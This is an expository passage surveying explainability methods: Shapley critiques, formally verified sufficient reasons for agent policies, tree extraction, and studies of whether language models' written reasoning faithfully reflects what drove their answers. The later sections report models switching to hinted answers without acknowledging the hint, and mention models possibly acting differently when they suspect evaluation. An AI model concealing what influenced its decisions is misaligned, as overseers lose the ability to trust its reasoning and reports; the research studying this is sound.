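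Scores can also mislead readers about which inputs matter at all. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Their main example is a function of four yes-or-no inputs, which behaves like an alarm with a switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds only if the switch is on and exactly one sensor has tripped. Suppose the switch is on and no sensor has tripped, so the alarm is silent. The only minimal sufficient reason is that all three sensors are quiet. The switch is irrelevant because the alarm would be silent with the switch off too. Yet the switch gets the largest score, with a Shapley value of 0.17 compared with −0.12 for each sensor.

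This happens because the Shapley value averages over other states. Across all 16 states, learning that the switch is on raises the probability of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every function of four yes-or-no inputs except the two that always give the same output. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one in at least one state. A function counts toward that 62% even if this happens in only one of its 16 states. Across all states, it happened about 10% of the time, and an irrelevant input got the top score in fewer than 0.2% of cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outscore relevant ones however many yes-or-no inputs a function has.

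The opposite mistake is also possible. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two inputs. When the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. When the first is 0, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. If both inputs are 1, the first alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second input's is 0.25.

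Marques-Silva and Huang's examples don't go as far as their conclusion that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. The switch's score is a correct answer to a question about averages. It is misleading only for someone who wants to know what this decision depends on, though that probably includes many people who look at such scores.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but basing $v$, the value of a set of inputs, on whether the set is sufficient. Suppose $v$ is 1 for every sufficient set and 0 for every other. Irrelevant inputs then always score zero, which solves the problem with the alarm. The first car's scores become 2/3 for the obstacle and 1/6 each for speed and wet road. But the second car's scores are the same, so a reader still cannot tell from the repaired scores which sets are sufficient.

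### Searching for a counterexample

Anyone can check all eight states of the braking car, but a neural network with continuous inputs has infinitely many possible states. Checking it requires a solver, a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*. To test whether a set of inputs is sufficient, the solver takes the network's equations, holds the inputs in the set at their current values, and searches for values of the other inputs that would make the network choose a different action. The set is sufficient if the solver proves that no such values exist. Any values it finds are a counterexample.

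To find a minimal reason, the program starts with every input fixed and tries to free them one at a time. For the first car, it might go like this:

| Input to free | Question for the solver | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Could a fast car on a wet road not brake? | Yes, if there is no obstacle | Keep it |
| Fast | Could a car facing an obstacle on a wet road not brake? | No | Drop it |
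| Wet | Could a car facing an obstacle not brake? | Yes, if it is slow and the road is dry | Keep it |

The resulting reason consists of the obstacle and the wet road. If the program had tried to free the wet road before the speed, it would have found the other reason. The method needs only one query per input, but it may not find the smallest possible reason. In one of Bassan and colleagues' examples, it can stop at a reason with two inputs even though the third input alone is sufficient.

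A program can find the smallest reason for a decision by first looking for changes that would alter it. The first car would stop braking if the obstacle disappeared, or if the speed and the road both changed. A sufficient reason must include at least one of the inputs in each of these changes, because otherwise the decision could change while the reason still held. The smallest reasons are therefore the obstacle with the speed, and the obstacle with the wet road. Here, the program can use the same information to answer both "why?" and "why not?" This method is often fast for neural networks, because small changes to their inputs often alter their decisions.

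Each query can still be very slow. A typical neuron in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. That gives two cases per neuron and up to $2^n$ combinations for $n$ neurons. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The early deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues also received 28,224 pixel values at a time, so freeing them one by one would take 28,224 queries about a large network.

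### Reasons for a sequence of actions

Bassan and colleagues extended sufficient reasons to runs of several actions. A reason for a run of $k$ steps is a list of sets $E_1, \ldots, E_k$, one for each step. It is sufficient if every possible run that matches the real one on those inputs has the same actions:

$$\forall x_1, \ldots, x_k:\; \bigl(x_{t+1} \text{ can follow } x_t,\ \text{and } x_t \text{ matches the run on } E_t\bigr) \rightarrow N(x_t) = a_t \text{ for every } t$$

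Reasons can be shorter because of the condition on which states can follow one another. If a robot's target never moves, for example, fixing the target's position at the first step also fixes it at every later step, so the reason needs to include it only once.

The most direct way to check such a reason is to put $k$ copies of the network into one query, but the number of neurons grows with every step. Explaining each step separately is much faster, but it repeats information that earlier steps already determine. Bassan and colleagues' incremental method starts with every input fixed at every step, then frees what it can one step at a time, beginning with the first. Since all later inputs are still fixed, the first action that could change is the one at the current step. Each query therefore needs only one copy of the network, and the result is still minimal. To find the smallest reason,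 another method collects changes that would alter one action and works backwards to check whether earlier steps allow them.

They tested these methods on agents that had learned to reach a target on a grid with obstacles. The agents had eight inputs, and the 931 runs were up to 14 steps long. The averages cover only the runs that each method solved within the time limit of three hours per step:

| Method | Guarantee | Average time | Average number of inputs in the reason | Runs solved |
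|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | Sufficient | 1 second | 34 | 99.9% |
| All steps in one query | Minimal | 304 seconds | 33 | 98% |
| Incremental | Minimal | 1 second | 18 | 99.7% |
| All steps in one query | Smallest | 405 seconds | 14 | 29.8% |
| Backwards from changes | Smallest | 39 seconds | 7 | 99.7% |

The last two sizes are hard to reconcile, because both methods should find reasons of the same size for the same run, and the last method solved almost all the runs. The gain in speed is clear, however.

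In one eight-step run, five of the 64 input values were enough to determine the agent's whole path. These were four of its location readings at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth.

The researchers also explained the actions of a wheeled robot called TurtleBot, which has seven distance sensors and receives the angle and distance to its target. The backwards method solved 96.8% of its runs, in an average of 267 seconds. In these runs, every action except perhaps the last was a turn. When the robot turns on the spot, each distance reading moves to the next sensor, which is easy to write as an equation.

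For comparison, they took the top-scoring inputs from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model around the case being explained. Each set had as many inputs as the smallest sufficient reason. For single actions on the grid, LIME's set was sufficient 15% of the time and SHAP's 2% of the time. For runs of seven or more steps, neither method produced a sufficient set. The test is harsh, because neither method is designed to find sufficient sets, and with so few inputs allowed, one poor choice usually makes the set insufficient. But the results are good evidence that people should not treat the top-scoring inputs as enough to guarantee an action.

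These networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for the grid agents and two layers of 32 for the TurtleBot agents. Even 64 neurons have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations of cases, and Bassan and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

### Replacing the network with a tree

A sufficient reason covers one decision or one run. Proving that a whole policy follows a rule is easier if the policy is a decision tree. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used their VIPER method to train a tree to imitate a neural network, then proved properties of the tree.

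VIPER lets the current tree play and records which action the network would take in each state the tree reaches. It then fits a new tree to all the records so far and repeats the process. Because the records include states that the tree reached through its own mistakes, the tree can learn to recover from those mistakes.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward, measured by the same gap between Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. In Atari Pong, this produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point. The older method without these weights needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

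Bastani and colleagues proved four properties, each for a different tree:

| Task | What they proved | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent | The paddle never misses the ball | The ball starts in the upper half and has a minimum vertical speed |
| Balancing a pole on a cart that moves right | The pole stays near upright for the first ten steps | A linear approximation of the physics |
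| Balancing a pole on a cart that stays put | The system returns to balance after a small disturbance | A polynomial approximation of the physics |
| Atari Pong | In each of five sampled states, the action stays the same within a calculated distance | Nothing about how the game works |

The first proof checks 40 steps to show that the game never ends. If the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and always returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from that point.

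The tree for simplified Pong had a perfect average score over 50 test games, but the solver found a way for it to lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a test that leads to a safer action in such states. They found that a slightly longer paddle would also solve the problem. The solver proved that, with either change, the tree never loses.

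Similarly, in the pole experiment, the first tree for the stationary cart got a perfect score, but neither the tree nor the network it imitated was stable. The researchers had to train another tree to imitate a controller from classical engineering.

All these proofs are about the trees, so they don't apply to the agent's behavior if engineers keep the network and use the tree only to explain it. The original Pong network did not have the fault near the edge, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had others. Anyone who wants the guarantee must run the tree in place of the network. This also removes the usual objection to surrogates, that they may misrepresent the policy, because the tree is then the policy.

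Decision trees are faster to check than neural networks. In Atari Pong, VIPER took about three seconds to check each state. A solver for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

A tree that a solver can handle may still be hard for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot work through deep VIPER trees by hand. That is true of the whole policy, but single decisions are easier, since no path in the 769-node tree has more than 16 tests. The tests on a path guarantee the action at its endpoint, so together they form a sufficient reason for that action, though not always a minimal one.

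### Reasons that hold in almost every case

People may prefer a short reason with a few exceptions to a long one with none. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) uses reasons that only have to hold in a chosen share of states. For the first braking car, the obstacle alone is a reason at the 75% level, because the car brakes in three of the four states that include an obstacle. A program can prove the 75% figure here by counting every state.

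Saulières and colleagues use such reasons to explain how an agent reached an outcome. In their example, Bob is no longer hungry at the end of the day, and the most important recent action was eating. Just before eating, he was hungry and had a full fridge, and the program finds that these two facts are enough to make the outcome at least as likely as it was. It then treats them as a new goal and searches further back, where it finds that Bob went shopping. The full explanation is that he shopped and then ate. This method identifies which actions mattered to the outcome, while Bassan and colleagues' method identifies which inputs forced the actions.

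When there are too many states to count, a program can sample them. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, use sampling to find out how far a local explanation can be trusted. Their method looks for a box (a range for each feature) in which a complex model and a simple surrogate that explains it near one input agree within a set tolerance. Unlike a sufficient reason, which fixes some inputs exactly and leaves the others free, a box can allow every input to vary a little.

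The program guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the surrogate agrees with the model in at least 99% of the box. The calculation is the same kind as the one for the manager's 300 random states. If the two agreed in less than 99% of the box, they would have less than a 1% chance of agreeing at 459 random points in a row. The program may have to test many boxes before one passes, so it sets a stricter standard for each test to keep the overall risk of error below 1%.

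Finding the largest box is impractical because, as Havasi and colleagues prove, the number of model evaluations in the worst case grows roughly with the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is about 155 million for 30 features. Their method finds a box for each feature separately, then combines the features step by step. Whenever a random point shows a disagreement, the program adds it to a list of points to exclude and looks for a new box.

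They tested this on classifiers for five small datasets with 4 to 30 features. In one experiment, a surrogate gave no weight to one feature. The box was usually wide in that feature's direction if the model really ignored the feature and much narrower if the model used it, so a narrow box showed that the explanation was misleading.

The method needs only the model's outputs, so it could in principle also check an explanation of an agent's network. But the 99% refers to points spread evenly through the box, and an agent doesn't visit states evenly, so it could spend much of its time in the other 1%. An explanation with this guarantee is much better supported than an untested surrogate, but it would not be enough for the technician.

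### Logical rules without proof

An explanation written as logical rules can still be a statistical estimate. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) record an agent's behaviour and have a program learn logical rules that fit the records, using terms a person has defined in advance. They describe the rules as approximations of the agent's policy and measure how well the rules match its behaviour. They also compare rules from different stages of training to see how the policy changed.

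These rules can be useful, but they have the same weakness as other surrogates. Suppose a program learned the false rule that the warehouse robot docks after three hours of work. A solver could prove from this rule that the robot docks at least once in every four-hour shift. The deduction would be valid, but the conclusion would be false for a robot with a bigger battery. VIPER also learns its trees from records, but its proofs are about a tree that can replace the network.

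### Certificates from a scheduler

Reasons are easier to prove when the decision-making system already consists of explicit constraints. Najeeb Khan's *Why Not?* (2026) explains the decisions of a program that schedules satellite photographs. The program is an optimiser rather than a learned agent, and its constraints include storage limits and the need to send each image to a ground station.

If a customer asks why the scheduler rejected an order, the program adds a constraint that forces the order into the schedule. If no schedule is then possible, the program removes the other constraints one at a time and keeps only those needed to show that the order is impossible. The remaining constraints might be that the satellite can photograph the target only once and has no later contact with a ground station. The same procedure finds a minimal sufficient reason, with inputs in place of constraints.

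If the order is possible but would make the schedule worse, the program reports which other orders it would displace and how much value the schedule would lose. Khan's example of an impossible order seems to fit this case instead, because the order clashes with another customer's photograph, which the scheduler could drop unless some rule protected it.

On one test schedule, all 15 constraints cited in the explanations passed a check that they had contributed to the rejection. All seven suggested changes worked, and the explanations stayed the same when the solver ran with different random seeds. These perfect scores are unsurprising, because the explanations come from the constraints that the scheduler itself uses. By contrast, a method that worked separately from the scheduler cited the wrong cause in 29% of cases, and it gave an incomplete explanation whenever a rejection had several causes.

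Each explanation gives one set of constraints that blocks the order, but there may be others. Someone who arranges a new ground contact could then find that storage is also full. Khan's program therefore has a separate function to find the cheapest change that makes the order possible, which it checks by solving the whole schedule again.

Extraction times were practical for up to 200 orders and 30 satellites, but a deep Q-network has no such list of constraints to remove one by one. An engineer who can write down that list may not need reinforcement learning.

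### What a proof depends on

Every proof covers a stated set of cases, and changing the set can change the reason. If the first braking car drives only on motorways and always goes fast, the obstacle alone is a sufficient reason. If the proof must also cover combinations of sensor readings that never occur, the reason may need to include extra inputs to rule them out. Leaving those combinations out makes the reason shorter, but someone has to establish that they never occur.

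The proof also depends on the model. Bastani and colleagues' result for the moving cart covers only ten steps of simplified physics, so it doesn't rule out a real pole falling at the eleventh step. Solvers usually treat a network's calculations as exact, but the computer on a robot rounds its numbers, so an action that scores slightly higher than the alternatives in the proof could score lower on the robot.

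Even a perfect model and a complete rule don't help if the policy lacks the information to follow the rule. If the warehouse robot has no input that indicates a safety inspection, its policy must act the same way whether or not one is under way. A solver could then prove compliance only if the robot never docks, or if the building locks it out during inspections and the model includes the lock.

Like attributions calculated from the policy, sufficient reasons also don't show what the agent was trying to achieve.

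An action can also have too many reasons to list. Saulières and colleagues give an example of a state described by $n$ features in which any half of the first $n - 1$ features forms a minimal reason. With 21 features, there are 184,756 such reasons. A program can report just one, but when the researchers used a single reason as the agent's next goal, the goal was often too specific.

Finally, a reason may be short while the proof that it is sufficient is very long. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that no counterexample exists may have to deal with millions of combinations of neurons. The technician would see one line of that proof, "the robot does not dock while the lock is on", and would have to trust the solver, or a second program that checks the solver's work, for the rest.

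## Do the reasons a language model writes down explain or justify its actions?

The technician's one line of proof is in plain English, but a program can write similar sentences about every move an agent makes without having a proof for any of them.

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *Rationalization*, built such a program for Frogger, a video game in which the player crosses a road and a river. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, and collected 225 moves paired with the players' remarks. From these they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produces similar sentences for any move. They used these sentences to train a neural network of a kind developed for translating between languages. The network produces a reason for a move from the move itself and the states of the game before and after it.

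Their first experiment tested whether the reasons fitted the situation. The network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar for 69% to 80% of new moves, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. In the second experiment, 53 people watched videos of three robots that moved identically. One gave the network's reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People found the robot that gave reasons significantly more satisfying than each of the other two. One participant said it helped them get into the robot's mind.

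The sentences could not explain how the agent chose its move, because the network that writes them receives nothing from the calculation that chose it. The network would write the same sentence for two agents that made the same move for different reasons. It does receive the state after the move, which the agent did not have when it chose. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons need not reflect the real decision process. They compare them to the plausible reasons people make up when pressed, and accept some loss of accuracy in return for explanations that are quick and easy to follow.

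Both Frogger experiments are evidence of what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls plausibility, not of faithfulness.

### When the agent writes before it acts

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, computing each piece from the preceding text. Developers now train many of these models partly by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, then gives an answer or takes an action, and receives a reward if the result is good.

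This makes the written reasoning part of the computation, unlike the Frogger sentences. If a language model controls the warehouse robot and writes "the battery is at 15%" before "drive to the dock", the first phrase can affect the second.

But the model can respond directly to something in its instructions without writing about it, and rewarding good results does not require the model to mention every influence in its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence on both sides. Reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to do the task well, but models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. For example, a model probably needs the written steps when it multiplies two long numbers, but may not need them when it picks a film from a list.

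### Adding a hint

To test faithfulness, an experimenter can add a hint to the input and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the robot carries the small parcel without the hint, but docks when the line "the night manager thinks you should dock" is added to its instructions. If the robot's written reasoning mentions only the battery, that reasoning leaves out something that changed the decision.

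In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

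Young also graded the same reasoning with a second method, which searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods often disagreed:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
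| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the word search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. A model can mention a professor's opinion and then attribute its answer to something else. Claude's stricter standard is closer to what a user needs.

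Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is higher, at 74.8%, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the grading was more generous. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how faithful a model is in general.

Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer may omit the hint because it omits most of the reasoning.

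A model could get a perfect score on this test by crediting every hint, including those that made no difference. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore use a score that also penalises false credit:

$$G = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of hint-driven answers that a monitor identifies from the reasoning. Specificity is the share of other answers that the monitor correctly labels as not hint-driven. A model that always credits the hint has a specificity of 0, so its score is 0.

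### Changing ordinary inputs

Planted hints are artificial, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected behaviour in real conversations. An AI investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, a user asked the model Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in 30 out of 30 responses and wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 out of 30. The show was just as famous in both positions, so its fame cannot explain the difference.

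Reasoning can also leave out a cause without giving a false one. Another user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning included nothing about how to portray him. Replacing his name with a fictional one reduced the peace-seeking descriptions to 3 of 30.

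The same approach works for "why not?" answers. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidates and say what a rejected one lacked. In one example, a model said it rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence about the death, but not when the added sentence was unrelated and of similar length.

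The results were mixed. In a test of three models with four candidates per question, when only one of the two added sentences made the model switch to the rejected candidate, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the unrelated one (p = 0.021). The effect was not significant with six candidates or with three other models. Most clearly, an unrelated sentence had more effect when Rastogi added it to the candidate the model had named than to one it had not mentioned. Some switches may therefore have had little to do with the stated reason.

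*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same model can give different answers to the same input. This is a serious problem for any test that compares single responses. It affects Karvonen and colleagues' figures less because they compared 30 responses to each version of a prompt.

### Evidence that needs a check

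Mayne, Kang and colleagues defend these explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They asked other language models to predict what a model would do, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning written before the answer gave similar results.

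Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on unexpected behaviour in conversations and found that ordinary models' explanations did not help. They suggest the results differ because Mayne and colleagues studied decisions based on tables of data rather than conversations. If so, a model's explanations may be least useful when its behaviour is strange, which is often when people want them.

Training helps with some of this. Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning that let another model predict how the answer would change with the input. When the reasoning left out a hint's influence, they had the model rewrite it to mention the hint, then trained the model on the new version. This raised the score $G$ by 35 points for planted hints, but improved predictions by only 2 points for more general changes to a question. The gains did not extend to hints that argued against an answer.

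Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their experiments to train models to explain their own behaviour. The resulting explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Training models to predict how an edit would change their own behaviour worked much better. But when the researchers trained two small models on records of each other's behaviour, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This suggests the models were learning from the records and had no special access to their own workings.

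*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models do this more successfully, but the study treats the edits as evidence about behaviour, not as direct access to the model's reasoning. It also finds that a prompt can make the edits look more convincing while making them less faithful.

Written reasoning calls for the same caution. If it mentions a hint, an investigator has a possible cause to test, but a hint can also change the answer without being mentioned, as happened in about three in ten of Young's cases. Testing is often cheap: one of Karvonen and colleagues' full investigations costs about $1 to $2. Written reasoning matters most when nobody can run a clean test, such as when investigators want to know whether a model acted differently because it suspected it was being evaluated,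 but in those cases it is also hard to tell whether the reasoning is faithful.

### Reasons that a program can check

In *Procedure without Judgment* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues asked language models to explain the decisions of an access policy, a program that allows or blocks requests from AI agents. The researchers wanted minimal sufficient reasons, which name just enough facts about a request to guarantee the decision.

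The main policy, GlassGate, uses nine rules and ten facts about each request. In one case, it blocks an agent from emailing passwords or other credentials to a public web domain. The minimal sufficient reason for the block is the combination of the email tool, the domain and the credentials. The request also has a "destructive" purpose and two earlier violations on record, which look suspicious but are not needed to guarantee the block. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can find every minimal reason exactly.

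The language model is given the request and the decision but not the policy. It has 30 turns, in which it can test altered requests or use an exact checker to find out whether a set of facts is sufficient for the decision. A simple algorithm like the one from Bassan and colleagues, which tries dropping one input at a time, solves the task every time with ten checks.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of this algorithm at work or on correct solutions by larger models. They then tested the copies on new GlassGate requests and on three public policies that the copies had never seen:

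| Model | GlassGate: sufficient | GlassGate: minimal | New policies: sufficient | New policies: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 25% | 0% | 85% | 8% |
| Trained on 2,000 algorithm examples | 98% | 92% | 94% | 48% |
| Trained on 148 algorithm examples | 100% | 69% | 98% | 40% |
| Trained on 148 solutions by larger models | 78% | 53% | 77% | 50% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 73% | 56% | 90% | 54% |
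| Claude Haiku 4.5, without this training | 91% | 81% | 100% | 100% |

On the new policies, the two copies that learned from the algorithm gave sufficient reasons 94% and 98% of the time, but their rates of minimal reasons were 44 and 29 percentage points lower than on GlassGate, the policy they trained on. They still did much better than the model had before training.

High rates of sufficient reasons are fairly easy to reach, since a list of every fact is always sufficient and the untrained model already reached 85% on the new policies. Leaving out unnecessary facts is harder. The copies seem to have learned a fixed routine, because they made ten checks even for a policy with only three facts.

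A separate experiment trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the exact checker to determine the reward. This made no significant difference to the rate of minimal reasons on GlassGate (p = 0.80), and a second run ended at 6%. With an earlier version of the reward, which gave more weight to sufficiency, the model received a higher reward for adding unnecessary facts. The problem was the researchers' choice of what to reward, since the checker made no mistakes.

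A reason that passes this check is a formal justification of a claim about the policy. The guarantee comes from the checker, and the simple algorithm would have found a minimal reason without any language model. The result doesn't show that a language model can explain its own actions, because the decisions came from a short program, and a computer could examine every case the program handles.

### Putting certificates into plain language

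Someone still has to put a proof into words an auditor can read. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, June 2026) describes an attempt to automate this for certificates, the machine-checkable records that verification programs produce. A certificate might list the steps by which a financial process can reach a forbidden state.

One neural network turns the certificate into a sentence, copying the names of the states directly. A second network sees only the sentence and tries to rebuild the certificate. A program then compares the facts in the original, $F(C)$, with those in the rebuilt version, $F(C')$:

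$$\text{soundness} = \frac{|F(C) \cap F(C')|}{|F(C')|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|F(C) \cap F(C')|}{|F(C)|}$$

A sentence passes if its soundness is 1, meaning that the rebuilt certificate contains no wrong facts. The pass rate was 90.0% on 420 test certificates, and 82.4% when the test used sentence patterns that the networks had not seen in training. For general language models, the best of 16 pairings, with one model to write the sentence and one to rebuild the certificate, had a pass rate of 76.1%.

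The comparison favours the small networks because they had more attempts. They passed 90.0% of the time after trying up to 37 settings on the harder kinds of certificate and keeping the result that recovered the most of the original. Their best single setting passed 61.7% of the time, and the language models had one attempt each. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that 37 attempts would be slow and expensive with language models. They also acknowledge that fixed templates never introduce errors, and they used 48 templates to write the training sentences. The networks would be more useful for certificates that have no template, but they would need retraining for each new field.

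A sentence can also pass while leaving out a fact, because omissions lower coverage but not soundness. For example, the technician's line could still pass without the words "while the lock is on". Rodriguez and colleagues treat how much detail to include as an editorial choice that depends on the reader. People who run the financial processes found the sentences understandable, but the researchers have not yet tested whether readers draw the right conclusions from them.
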